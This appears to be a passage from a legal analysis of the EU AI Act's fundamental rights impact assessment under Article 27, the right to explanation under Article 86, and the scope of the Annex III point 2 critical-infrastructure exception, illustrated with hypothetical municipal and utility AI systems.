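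The GDPR helps only if the company used personal data and the decision was solely automated or depended decisively on an automated result. A system that uses households' individual records to choose which ones to disconnect could meet both conditions, but one that closes a valve when the pressure in a pipe drops would not meet the first.

### The proposal to amend Article 22

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, in the same package as the amendments to the AI Act. The GDPR changes are still under negotiation, so Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR apply in their original form.

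The Commission wanted to rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are permitted, and to make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. An online lender could then reject applicants automatically without having to show that employees could not assess them. This would make more automated decisions lawful, but it would not by itself remove the duty to explain them. It might shift some decisions from Article 86 to the GDPR, because companies would have less reason to involve an employee in them.

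The change may not survive. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that an early compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to have removed it. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's summary, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, mentions no change to Article 22 and reports that the Council would keep the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. Parliament still has to agree its own position, expected in February 2027 according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). The two institutions can negotiate a final text only after that, so the Commission's version of Article 22 could still return.

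## The fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27

Article 86 and the GDPR's right to an explanation help people after a decision, when a resident's payments, for example, may already have stopped. Article 27 requires some deployers to consider such harm in a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use an AI system.

### Which deployers must make an assessment

The text on the European Commission's page covers two groups:

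- **Public bodies and private entities that provide public services**, for every high-risk use in Annex III outside point 2.
- **All deployers, public or private**, of AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness (point 5(b)) or that assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance (point 5(c)).

A bank therefore has to assess its credit-scoring model even though lending is not a public service. It does not have to assess a tool that only detects financial fraud, because point 5(b) excludes such tools. A car insurer does not have to assess its pricing model either.

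If a supermarket chain and a city use the same AI tool to rank job applicants, the city must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment but the chain does not have to, although the tool is equally likely to discriminate in both cases. A rejected applicant can invoke Article 86 against both.

A privatised water company is a harder case. The Act does not define "public services". Recital 96 gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples. Water is not among them, but the list is open and no household can do without water, so the company very probably provides a public service. What it has to assess then depends on the system:

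- **An AI safety system that monitors pressure in the mains:** no assessment, because of the point 2 exception.
- **A credit check on customers who want to pay in instalments:** an assessment, because point 5(b) applies to every deployer.
- **The tool that ranks job applicants:** probably an assessment, because Article 27 refers to the kind of organisation and not to what it uses the system for.

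Article 27 clearly covers the city's hiring, even though hiring is an internal matter and not a public service. The company therefore has weak grounds for arguing that its hiring of engineers is exempt for that reason. Oddly, it has to examine how it chooses its engineers but not the system that could cut off a town's water.

### What the assessment contains

Article 27(1) lists six elements, (a) to (f). Suppose the city wants to use a second AI system, which recommends whether to approve applications for housing benefit. A short assessment might look like this, with invented figures:

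| Element | The city's entry |
|---|---|
| **(a)** The process in which the deployer will use the system | The system compares each application with past decisions and recommends approval or refusal. A caseworker decides. |
| **(b)** Period and frequency of use | Three years from 1 March 2028, for all new applications, about 900 a month. |
| **(c)** People and groups it is likely to affect | Applicants and their households, including children. People with several jobs, whose income is harder to verify, and people with disabilities that make the online form difficult. |
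| **(d)** Specific risks of harm | Wrongful refusal, which can lead to rent arrears and eviction. On the provider's figures, the system would wrongly recommend refusal for 18 of the 600 eligible applicants each month, including 8 of the 100 with several jobs. Many of these 100 are foreign nationals, so the errors may amount to indirect discrimination. |
| **(e)** Human oversight | Before a refusal, a caseworker reads the file without seeing the recommendation and has at least 20 minutes to do so. She can approve the application without asking a supervisor. |
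| **(f)** Measures if the harm occurs | A second team rechecks 50 refusals a month. If it finds more than two errors, the head of benefits suspends the system and the city reviews all refusals since the last check. Applicants can complain to a named office, which answers within two weeks. |

The entry under (d) depends heavily on information from the provider. If the instructions for use gave only the overall error rate of 3%, the city would not know that the rate is 8% for people with several jobs and 2% for everyone else. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), therefore advises deployers to check whether the provider has given them all the information Article 13 requires.

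A less careful city might write "there is a risk of bias" under (d) and "we will take appropriate measures" under (f). The first entry falls short because Article 27 requires specific risks. The second is harder to fault because the article sets no standard for the measures. It also does not expressly require the city to prevent harm rather than react to it. FRA still treats prevention as an essential part of the assessment, because steps the deployer has already taken to reduce a risk change the risk being assessed.

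Most importantly, none of the elements requires the city to consider whether it should use the system at all. This is the last step of FRA's own four-step method, in which the deployer has to consider whether the interference with people's rights is necessary, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk compared with ways of reaching the same goal without AI. For the housing-benefit system, the city would need to know how often its caseworkers wrongly refuse people without the system. If they make 30 such mistakes a month, the system may well be an improvement, but the city would struggle to justify it if they make only five.

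### First use, updates and notice to the authority

The city must finish the assessment before it first uses the system. In similar cases, it can rely on an earlier assessment or one by the provider. A provider's assessment can help with error rates, but the provider does not know how many caseworkers the city employs or how much time they have, so the city will normally have to write (a), (b) and (e) itself.

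The duty applies from 2 December 2027, with the same exemption for older systems as Article 86. For systems intended for public authorities, that exemption ends on 2 August 2030. Since those systems will have been in use long before then, the sensible reading is that the assessment must be ready by that date.

A deployer must update the assessment if it "considers" that one of the six elements has changed. If budget cuts reduce the caseworkers' reading time from 20 minutes to five, the city has to revise (e) and probably (d). However, Article 27 sets no date for a review, so a city that never rereads the assessment may not notice that it is out of date.

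After the assessment, the deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and send it a completed questionnaire. The deployer does not need the authority's approval and can start using the system without waiting for a reply. Deployers may be exempt from the notification requirement in cases covered by Article 46(1), which lets an authority allow urgent use of a system before its conformity assessment, for example to protect people's lives.

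### How it differs from a data protection impact assessment

The city also needs a data protection impact assessment under Article 35 of the GDPR, because the housing-benefit system processes personal data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk. This assessment overlaps with the one under Article 27 but covers some different questions.

| | Fundamental rights impact assessment | Data protection impact assessment |
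|---|---|---|
| **Who makes it** | The deployers that Article 27 names | Any controller whose processing is likely to pose a high risk |
| **Personal data** | Not necessary | Necessary |
| **Risks it covers** | Harm to the people and groups the system is likely to affect | Risks to the rights and freedoms of the people whose data the controller processes |
| **Necessity and proportionality** | Not among the six elements | The controller must assess both |
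| **Views of the people affected** | Optional, under a recital | The controller must seek them "where appropriate" |
| **Role of the authority** | Normally receives the results, but does not have to approve them | Advises before processing starts if a high risk remains, and can prohibit the processing |

The city would use the data protection assessment to check whether it needs applicants' bank statements, who can read them and when it deletes them, and the fundamental rights assessment to work out what happens to a family it wrongly refuses. *AI in the public sector*, a comparison of the two assessments by the Dutch legal consultancy ICTRecht, points out that an AI system can comply fully with the GDPR and still infringe fundamental rights. For example, the city could handle everyone's data correctly while its system is wrong about eligible people with several jobs four times as often as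 about others.

In law, though, the data protection assessment demands more than the fundamental rights assessment. Only the data protection assessment requires the city to justify the project, and only it can lead an authority to stop the project beforehand. The fundamental rights assessment covers a wider range of harms but requires less of the deployer once the deployer has found one.

The European Parliament and Council amended Article 27(4) in 2026 to reduce the duplication. Under the original wording, the fundamental rights assessment had to "complement" a data protection assessment that already met some of the same obligations. The deployer may now refer to the relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy them in. This saves work without removing any of the six elements. But the market surveillance authority may receive a questionnaire that refers to a document it does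 not have, because Article 27 does not require the deployer to attach the data protection assessment.

Article 27(5) already required the AI Office to develop a template for the questionnaire. The amendment added only that the template must allow such cross-references where relevant. The AI Office does not appear to have published the template yet. FRA reported in December 2025 that it was helping to write it, and Aona's *AI Impact Assessment Template*, a vendor's guide from after the June 2026 vote on the amendment, still described the AI Office's template as in development.

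If the template is late, the city must still make the assessment, because Article 27(1) does not depend on the template. However, the city could not give notice in the required form. Other tools already exist, such as the Dutch government's assessment for algorithms, known as FRAIA in English and IAMA in Dutch. According to ICTRecht, an update in February 2026 aligned it with the AI Act. The Dutch assessment also covers simple rule-based programs that are not AI.

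### What affected people get from it

Article 27 does not require the city to consult anyone. Recital 96 says that deployers could, where appropriate, involve representatives of the groups concerned, independent experts and civil society organisations. FRA considers consultation crucial to getting the assessment right. In the housing-benefit case, a tenants' association might tell the city that people with several jobs often receive one of their payslips after the application deadline, which the provider's instructions would not mention.

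People also have no right under Article 27 to read the assessment. A public authority generally has to put a summary in a public EU database, but not for uses in policing, migration or asylum. National freedom of information law may give access to the full document, but a bank's customers usually cannot rely on it.

Nobody can use Article 27 to contest the content of an assessment, but a person who obtains a copy of the assessment can use it in her own case. Suppose the city refuses housing benefit to a woman with two jobs. She learns from the assessment that the system makes more mistakes about people like her, and that a caseworker should have read her file without seeing the recommendation. She can then ask under Article 86 whether that happened, which she would probably not have known to ask without the assessment. If it did not happen, she has a strong argument for her appeal, although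 national law determines whether a departure from the assessment makes the refusal unlawful.

### How well organisations assess these risks

The best evidence comes from FRA, which carried out 38 interviews between summer 2024 and early 2025. Eleven were with providers, ten with deployers, five with organisations that were both, and twelve with independent or former insiders and other experts. The interviews covered AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. They did not cover critical infrastructure. FRA also spoke to 18 members of the public.

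None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical performance and legal or business risks. More of them considered discrimination than in FRA's 2020 study, but they often took no action as a result. One employer had measured its system's bias by gender and age, which raised awareness but led to no new measures or policies.

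The interviewees seldom mentioned the right most closely connected with their field. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. In public benefits, five of the eight respondents from providers and deployers raised discrimination and five raised privacy or data protection. None mentioned the right to social security and social assistance, though one provider mentioned loss of income. An assessment by these organisations might therefore have missed the first risk in the city's table, that an eligible family loses its benefit and then its home.

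Self-assessment can also miss a risk that the deployer looked for. An organisation that used AI to predict prisoners' behaviour told FRA that two audits had found no bias in the variables. An expert said that the same system appeared to assign systematically higher risk levels to Roma prisoners. FRA does not establish who was right, but an authority that read only the deployer's assessment would not know about the dispute.

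Many interviewees relied on human oversight as a safeguard. FRA warns that oversight is not enough on its own, because people tend to trust a system's output too much. It was usually unclear why an organisation had chosen a particular safeguard or whether anyone had tested it. In the city's table, entry (e) would be much stronger if the city had first tested its human oversight on old files with known errors.

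Part of the difficulty is practical, because an organisation cannot find out whether a system disadvantages an ethnic minority without knowing who belongs to that minority. Several interviewees did not have data on ethnicity or did not know whether they could use them. One recruitment provider used nationality as a stand-in and admitted that it was a poor one. Article 4a, added by the 2026 amendment, lets deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, including data on ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and they meet strict safeguards, but it does not oblige them to look for bias.

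FRA's sample is small and not representative. The interviews took place before Article 27 applied or any template existed, so they don't show how well organisations will comply with it. Failing to mention a right in an interview is also weaker evidence of overlooking it than leaving it out of a written assessment, and some respondents did recognise further risks when FRA prompted them. However, FRA had trouble finding people willing to be interviewed, and those who agreed may have been more confident about their practices than those who refused. If so, practices in general would be worse than the findings suggest.

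*FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 15 assessments in which Dutch government organisations followed a structured method. Privacy-web.nl's *IAMA nuttig hulpmiddel voor gesprek over mensenrechten* reports that many participants began as sceptics but came to value the discussion between legal, ethical and technical staff, though they found the process time-consuming at times and some questions less relevant. FRA notes that some of the organisations lacked the necessary expertise. The results are encouraging, but Utrecht University both developed the method and helped to run the pilot, and participants' satisfaction does not prove that fewer people suffered harm.

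### A burden or a formality

Organisations that already face several sets of digital rules may see Article 27 as one more burden. An FRA interviewee from an organisation that builds and uses AI for public benefits said the organisation was "somewhat drowning" in well-meaning guidelines and regulations. Aona, which sells to such organisations, says a good assessment takes weeks. That would be a lot of work for a small town with two lawyers and six AI systems.

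The duty is fairly narrow, and deployers can reuse much of their work. Most private companies are exempt, similar systems can share an assessment, and the city can now take whole passages from its data protection assessment. Screening also reduces the work. An expert who assesses AI systems for clients told FRA that their organisation uses a model with questions about 50 fundamental rights, and that describing the system first lets them quickly rule out the irrelevant ones. Many interviewees who found the rules difficult wanted a template and practical examples, which suggests that uncertainty is a large part of the burden. FRA also argues that such assessments lead to better technology, which is plausible, but its interviews did not test this.

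The opposite complaint is that the assessment is a formality. The deployer judges its own project, need not consult anyone, and can go ahead whatever it finds. The authority only receives the results, and the Act's own list of fines does not include Article 27. FRA partly shares this concern, since it concludes that self-assessment works only alongside independent, well-funded oversight.

In defence of the duty, an expert on AI in employment told FRA that nobody in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal seems to have asked whether the system violated fundamental rights, and that officials would probably have abandoned it if someone had. This is speculation, and officials who wanted the system might have written a reassuring answer. But a written assessment does at least leave a record. If the city states that 8 of 100 eligible applicants with several jobs will get a wrong recommendation, it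 cannot later tell a court or an equality body that it could not have known about these errors.

The complaint that the assessment is a formality is the stronger of the two. Better templates and shared text can reduce the burden, but the assessment would still have no consequences. Under Article 27, the city could find that its system is considerably less accurate than its caseworkers, report this to the authority and start using the system the next day. Anyone who wanted to stop it would have to rely on other law, such as the GDPR or the ban on discrimination.

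## Which infrastructure systems fall under Annex III point 2

Articles 27 and 86 both exclude the AI systems in Annex III, point 2. The European Commission's draft classification guidelines restate this point as covering AI systems meant to serve as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The draft also requires that a member state has designated the operator as a critical entity.

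Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a "safety component". The AI leak detector that cut off the resident's gas clearly does. A system that runs a water company's pumps more cheaply may also count, depending on what happens when it fails.

### The six sectors

The draft defines the scope of each sector using a list of essential services that the Commission adopted under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive (Directive (EU) 2022/2557). The directive is meant to keep essential operators running through attacks, accidents and natural disasters.

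- **Digital infrastructure:** internet exchange points, domain name services, cloud computing, data centres, content delivery networks, trust services such as electronic signatures, and public communications networks.
- **Road traffic:** traffic control by road authorities, and intelligent transport systems.
- **Water:** drinking water and waste water.
- **Gas:** everything from production and storage to supply, but not oil.
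- **Heating:** district heating and cooling.
- **Electricity:** generation, transmission, distribution, supply, storage and some market services, but not hydrogen.

Heating therefore means a network that pipes heat to buildings, not a boiler in someone's flat. Point 2 does not cover AI safety components in nuclear energy production, though it could cover those in the ordinary electrical parts of a nuclear power station. Railways and aviation are not on the list. Their AI safety components can still be high-risk through the product route, but Article 86 does not apply to that route.

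Including waste water stretches the phrase "supply of water" somewhat. The draft's only sewage example is a system that predicts overflows affecting drinking water, so it is unclear whether a system that only prevents sewage from flooding cellars would count.

### Recital 55 and cybersecurity

According to Recital 55, the legislators listed these systems because their failure could endanger lives and health on a large scale and noticeably disrupt ordinary social and economic life. The recital describes a safety component of infrastructure as a system that directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity or people's health, safety and property, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. Its examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. The fire alarm example meets the second condition because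 a data centre can process data without a fire alarm.

The recital excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. The draft's examples include an AI honeypot, which is a decoy that lures attackers, and a tool that detects suspicious email addresses. The exclusion does not cover a system that monitors a gas network for hackers and also shuts valves when the pressure becomes dangerous, because that system also has a safety role.

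The exclusion is hard to justify by the size of the risk, since an attack on a grid's control software can black out a city. It also applies only to infrastructure. Under the products chapter of the European Commission's draft, a cybersecurity component can be a safety component if its failure could endanger people or property. An AI tool that protects a lift's controls from hackers could therefore qualify, even though one that protects a power grid could not.

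### The old and new definitions of a safety component

Article 3(14) defines "safety component" for the whole Act. Until July 2026, a component qualified if it fulfilled a safety function for the product or AI system it belonged to, or if its failure or malfunction could endanger people's health and safety or property. The Act did not define "safety function".

The European Parliament and Council kept both ways of qualifying and defined the first. A component now has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property. Recital 7 of the amending regulation adds that the provider determines this purpose, and that working inside a regulated product is not enough by itself. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm guide, describes the new definition as narrower, which is true of the first way of qualifying, but the amendment left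 the wording of the second unchanged.

The second matters because a provider cannot avoid it by describing the system differently. The draft's chapter on products gives the example of an AI system that improves the fuel efficiency of a household gas appliance. Although improving efficiency is not a safety function, the system is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. An AI system that only schedules the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because the worst result is a cold room or a higher bill.

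The 2026 amendment also added three paragraphs to Article 6, and two of them change what counts as a safety component. Under Article 6(1a), a system is not a safety component if it is used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1b) overrides this for any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. Article 6(1a) applies "for the purposes of this Regulation", so the two paragraphs affect infrastructure as well as products.

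Article 6(1b) does not mention property, although Article 3(14) does. Suppose a water company uses AI to run its pumps when electricity is cheapest, and a malfunction could burst a main and flood some empty warehouses without putting anyone in danger. Under Article 3(14) the system is a safety component, because its failure endangers property. The company could reply that Article 6(1a) excludes pure cost optimisation from the definition and that Article 6(1b) does not restore it. The better answer is that Article 6(1a) never applied, because pumping at a pressure that can burst a main is hardly a "non-safety" aspect. But the company's argument is not absurd, and no court has ruled on it.

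### A traffic-flow optimiser

Suppose a city buys an AI system that adjusts the traffic lights at 60 junctions every few seconds. In its brochure, the provider promises 12% shorter journeys and does not mention accidents.

The system has no safety function under the first part of Article 3(14), because its purpose is to save drivers time. Article 6(1a) points the same way, since shorter journeys are a matter of performance and efficiency. Whether Article 6(1b) reverses this result depends on how the system can fail, and here the design matters:

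- **The system controls the lights directly and could show green to two crossing streams of traffic.** A malfunction could cause a collision, so it is a safety component.
- **A separate controller, with no AI in it, makes conflicting green lights impossible.** The worst the system can do is cause gridlock.
- **The system only recommends new timings, which an engineer reviews before changing anything.** A bad recommendation wastes the engineer's time, or makes the queues longer if she accepts it. It is very probably not a safety component.

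Gridlock is the hard case. The draft's chapter on products defines endangerment as an increase in hazard and excludes inconvenience and minor loss of service, so ten more minutes in a queue would not count. But the draft's chapter on infrastructure lists blocked ambulances among the dangers when a traffic control system fails, and a gridlocked junction outside a hospital could kill someone.

The two paragraphs are in tension because Article 6(1a) depends on a system's purpose and Article 6(1b) on the consequences of its failure. Almost any system that controls physical equipment can hurt someone through a long enough chain of events. If every such chain counted, Article 6(1a) would exclude little more than advisory tools and office software, but a provider could market citywide traffic-light control as a convenience if the test were limited to immediate injury.

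The wording supports a position in between. Article 6(1b) covers systems whose failure "would" endanger health and safety, which suggests more than a remote possibility, and the draft likewise disregards purely theoretical failures. It also makes sense to judge the system as the city will install it, with its backups. But the provider has to classify the system before selling it and may not know what other controls a city has. A provider that relies on a separate controller to keep the system out of the high-risk category should tell buyers in the instructions not to use the system without one.

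Whether the system falls under point 2 can also change if the city starts using it for more than efficiency, for example by holding back traffic near a school at closing time to prevent accidents.

### The six safety functions in the draft guidelines

For products, the Commission's draft accepts both ways of qualifying as a safety component. For infrastructure, it accepts a system only if it performs one of six safety functions:

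1. **Monitoring and detecting** situations that may directly lead to physical harm, such as falling pressure that indicates a gas leak.
2. **Detecting the need for maintenance or inspection**, where neglect may directly lead to physical harm, such as wear on a part that holds back high pressure.
3. **Preventing harm**, for instance by not letting a pump start when it behaves abnormally.
4. **Controlling or limiting harm**, for instance by lowering the pressure in a damaged main.
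5. **Mitigating the consequences of harm**, for instance with an automatic safe stop.
6. **Controlling or supervising another system** that performs a safety function.

The resident's leak detector performs the first function when it infers a leak and the fifth when it cuts off the gas. The Article 6(3) filter is unlikely to help the gas company. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that the filter covers minor tasks, and a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than those.

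The draft includes only these functions, so it leaves out systems that qualify because their failure would be dangerous. This is hard to reconcile with Article 6(1b), which the legislators adopted after the Commission published the draft. The first version of the traffic-flow optimiser, which can cause collisions, would be a safety component under the Act even if its only purpose is to save time, and guidelines cannot exclude it.

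The draft also ties the first five functions to the physical integrity of the infrastructure. This is narrower than Recital 55, which also covers systems that protect people rather than equipment. Suppose a water company uses AI to detect dangerous bacteria in drinking water. The bacteria do not damage the pipes, so the system might not qualify on a strict reading of the draft. It clearly qualifies under Article 3(14), because its purpose is to prevent illness.

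For borderline systems, the draft also considers whether a backup could prevent the harm. This is why a tool that only predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance falls outside point 2, even though detecting maintenance needs is on the list. The draft also holds that a component designed solely to prevent damage by third parties should not count as a safety component, yet it places security cameras around a power station inside point 2, although they seem to serve only that purpose.

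### Examples on each side of the line

The table shows the Commission's own examples. Those in the middle column are high-risk only if the operator is a designated critical entity.

| Sector | Inside point 2 | Outside point 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Road traffic** | Monitoring traffic and adjusting the lights | Analysing traffic data to give advice, without directly changing anything on the road |
| **Water** | Sensing pressure in the drinking-water network | No example |
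| **Electricity: running the grid** | Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, such as a shutdown | Forecasting demand, where separate systems handle safety |
| **Electricity: guarding the grid** | Watching the perimeter with cameras, radar and drone control systems | Monitoring the grid's communication networks for cyberattacks |
| **Digital infrastructure** | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicting the load on a network |
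| **Gas** | No example | Predicting pipeline maintenance, where safety systems work independently |
| **Heating** | No example | Patrolling a heating plant with robots that can only detect problems |

The road traffic examples are easy to tell apart because one system changes the traffic lights and the other informs the people who change them. Perimeter surveillance and cybersecurity monitoring differ more in how an intruder gets in than in how much damage the intruder could do. They are treated differently because of Recital 55.

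The draft is least helpful on anomaly detection. It includes in point 2 a system that supports decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns. It excludes a system that finds anomalies in grid operating data for a human operator to check, and another that warns the control centre of an impending outage so that staff can switch loads in time. The stated reason is that the excluded systems only add to the operator's options, but the included system only supports decisions too. The real difference may be that other safeguards back up the excluded systems, which the draft mentions for the outage warning. A grid company with an ordinary anomaly detector could cite whichever example supported the classification it wanted.

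The heating robots raise a similar problem. The draft excludes them because they can detect a danger but not act on it, although detecting dangerous situations is the first of the draft's six safety functions.

The draft is also inconsistent about whether it matters that the infrastructure can work without the system. It gives this as a reason to exclude the traffic analysis tool, yet it includes a system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges, which it compares to an emergency button, even though the bridge can be managed without it. Recital 55 supports including the bridge system, because it describes safety components as not necessary for the infrastructure to function.

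The draft seems too generous in classifying at least one system as high-risk. It includes a real-time translation tool for a transport control centre and its drivers because clear communication contributes to safety. The same reasoning would cover a radio, and the tool does not meet the draft's own test because it does not directly protect the physical integrity of anything.

By contrast, the draft excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances at intervals such as 15 minutes. It states that a malfunction could mislead market players, affect the grid's stability and cause problems with the electricity supply, but that there is no direct link between the system and potential harm. This is defensible because traders and grid operators decide how to act on the forecast, so an error does not lead directly to a blackout. It would be much less defensible if the system automatically switched off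 supply based on its forecast, since even a short blackout can endanger someone who depends on a ventilator at home.

### The critical-entity condition

Suppose two water companies buy the same AI pressure sensor. One supplies a capital city, and its government has designated it as a critical entity. The other supplies a town of 4,000 people and has not been designated. On the draft's interpretation, the sensor is high-risk only when the first company uses it. McCann FitzGerald confirms that the same system falls outside point 2 when a non-designated company uses it.

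The Commission derives this condition from Article 3(62) of the Act, which takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. But the directive defines critical infrastructure as the assets, networks and systems necessary for an essential service. Designation of the operator by a member state is part of the separate definition of a critical entity, which Article 3(62) does not refer to. The town's water supply depends on its pipes as much as the capital's does. Moreover, in point 2 the word "critical" appears before "digital infrastructure" but not before the other sectors, although it is in the heading for the whole point.

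There are reasons for the Commission's reading. Recital 55 addresses large-scale harm, and a small waterworks may lack the staff and money to comply with the rules for high-risk systems. Designation also makes it clear to operators whether they are covered, at least once their government has made its decisions, which the directive required by 17 July 2026. But if the legislators had wanted to exempt small operators, they could have referred to critical entities by name. A court that starts from the wording may well reject the condition.

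It also fits awkwardly with a law that requires providers to classify systems before selling them. A sensor manufacturer may not know which of its customers are critical entities, and operators may want to keep that status confidential. The Commission replies that a manufacturer can build every sensor to the high-risk standard, and that a critical entity can require this in its contract without saying why. This solves the manufacturer's problem, but someone whose water supply fails may still be unable to find out whether the water company's AI system counts as high-risk.

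### The state of the guidelines and the objections to them

The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and closed its consultation on 23 July, a month later than first planned. Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* forecast the final guidelines by the end of 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted them yet. The draft will need more than light editing because it quotes the old Article 3(14) and does not deal with Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b).

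Business groups mostly think that the draft covers too much, as Borak reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (2026). In its response, the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry asks the Commission to exclude network optimisation, load balancing and anomaly detection unless the AI directly controls a safety-critical function or protection mechanism. It worries that any AI system in network operations could become high-risk because its failure might indirectly contribute to an interruption of service. To prevent this, it wants a dangerous failure to count only if:

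- the AI has material control over a safety-critical function;
- the harm is direct and reasonably foreseeable;
- the harm does not depend on remote or exceptional events;
- the assessment takes account of backups, human oversight and independent safety systems.

The last two are sensible and close to what the draft already does. The first would go too far if it excluded every system that only informs a person. A grid operator with seconds to decide on a shutdown will usually act on what the screen shows, so a missing alarm can be as dangerous as a switch that fails to open.

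Eurelectric (2025), the European electricity industry association, had made a similar request in an earlier consultation. It wanted to limit the high-risk category to systems that directly affect safety components, and warned that companies might otherwise shut down useful algorithms because they lacked the resources to comply. It also asked whether a company that uses its own high-risk system would have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27 exempts systems in point 2 from this requirement.

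By contrast, the Florence School of Regulation reports that stakeholders and researchers often consider the definition of a safety component too narrow, because it may leave out uses such as demand-side management, in which software shifts when customers consume electricity. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance* reports that CDT Europe, a digital rights organisation, warned that several of the draft's examples could lead to inconsistent application. The anomaly detectors show that inconsistent application is a real risk for infrastructure.

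### A system outside point 2 is usually not a listed system at all

Suppose an electricity company expects a shortage on a cold evening. Its AI system forecasts demand in each district, and staff use the forecast to choose which district to disconnect for two hours. A customer in that district asks for an explanation under Article 86. Judging by the Commission's examples, a demand forecast is not a safety component, so the exception for point 2 does not apply to her request.

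A person affected by an electricity demand forecasting system that falls outside point 2 still has no right to an explanation under Article 86. That article covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and nothing else in Annex III covers forecasting electricity demand. The person is in a weaker position than if the system fell under point 2, because the company using it has none of a deployer's duties for high-risk systems, such as keeping logs.

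The result is different if another entry in Annex III covers the system. If the same company uses AI to check whether a customer is creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, the credit entry applies, and she can ask for an explanation of a refusal. If it uses AI to assign repair jobs according to how individual technicians have behaved or performed, the employment entry applies, and a technician who loses shifts as a result can ask why. That entry concerns decisions about workers, so it doesn't give the same right to a customer who waits three days for the repair.

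Some systems may fall under both point 2 and another entry in Annex III. Perimeter cameras that protect a power station, for example, could also identify people by their faces, which the biometrics entry covers. Such a system might mistake a delivery driver for a known intruder, leading the operator to ban him from the site. Read literally, Article 86 excludes any system that point 2 lists, even if the biometrics entry lists it as well. A court could instead limit the exception to the cameras' safety function and let the driver request an explanation of the identification. This narrower reading better suits an exception to a right, but the text does not settle the question.

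The customer who lost her electricity would not gain a right to an explanation under Article 86 by disputing the classification. If she persuaded a court that the system is a safety component because a wrong forecast would endanger people, the company would have to comply with the rules for high-risk systems, but the exception for point 2 would still allow it to refuse her an explanation.

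## What the point 2 exception removes, why it was made and what remains

The AI Act exempts the infrastructure safety systems in Annex III, point 2, from the right to an explanation, the fundamental rights impact assessment and registration in the EU's database, and provides a substitute only for registration. The wording of the exception varies across the three articles, as the European Commission's text of Article 86, its *Article 49* page and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 27 AI Act Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* show.

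| Provision | Systems it excepts | What applies instead |
|---|---|---|
| **Article 86:** explanation | "systems listed under point 2 thereof" | Nothing |
| **Article 27:** assessment | systems "intended to be used in the area listed in point 2" | Nothing |
| **Article 49(1):** registration by providers | systems "referred to in point 2" | Registration at national level |
| **Article 49(3):** registration by public deployers | systems "listed in point 2" | Registration at national level |

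### National registration

Providers must enter most other Annex III systems in an EU database that is largely public. Statewatch's *Annex II* lists what an entry contains, including the member states where the system is available, a copy of the EU declaration of conformity and the electronic instructions for use. The instructions describe a system's purpose and accuracy, so the resident whose benefit the city suspended could look up how reliable the fraud score is supposed to be, but she would find nothing in the database about the AI leak detector that cut off her gas.

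Article 49(5) covers national registration in a single sentence, which does not specify who has to register a system, what the entry must contain or whether the public may read it. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* page simply tells those responsible for infrastructure systems to contact their national authorities. One member state could therefore publish its register while another kept it secret.

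Article 49(2) requires providers to register a system in the EU database if they rely on the filter in Article 6(3) to conclude that it is not high-risk, even though it falls in a listed area. This duty has no exception for infrastructure. A pressure monitor that passed through the filter would therefore appear in the EU database, while a high-risk monitor would appear only in a national register. This will seldom happen, because the filter rarely fits a safety component, but the result is odd if the exception is meant to keep information about infrastructure out of public view. The Commission had proposed abolishing the duty for all systems. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) reports that the legislators kept it in a weaker form.

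### Systems that fall under two points of Annex III

The biometrics entry in point 1 covers cameras at a power station that identify people by their faces at a distance. It would not cover a gate that only checks whether the person holding a badge is its owner, because the Act treats that check as biometric verification. If the cameras guard the turbines and count as a safety component, point 2 lists them too. As in the earlier example of the delivery driver, it is then unclear whether Article 86 excludes the whole system or only its safety function. A court has less reason to separate the safety function from the rest of the system under Article 49, because systems listed in point 2 must still be registered, nationally instead of in the EU database.

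Suppose instead that the power station is publicly owned and the cameras protect only the staff car park. The cameras are probably not a safety component, and point 2 does not list them. If they mistake a maintenance contractor for someone on a watchlist and the operator bars her from the site for a week, she can ask for an explanation under Article 86. The system also belongs in the EU database. It is less clear whether Article 27 requires the operator to carry out an assessment. A power station is critical infrastructure, so the operator could argue that it uses the cameras in "the area listed in point 2" and is exempt, even though the cameras are high-risk only because of point 1.

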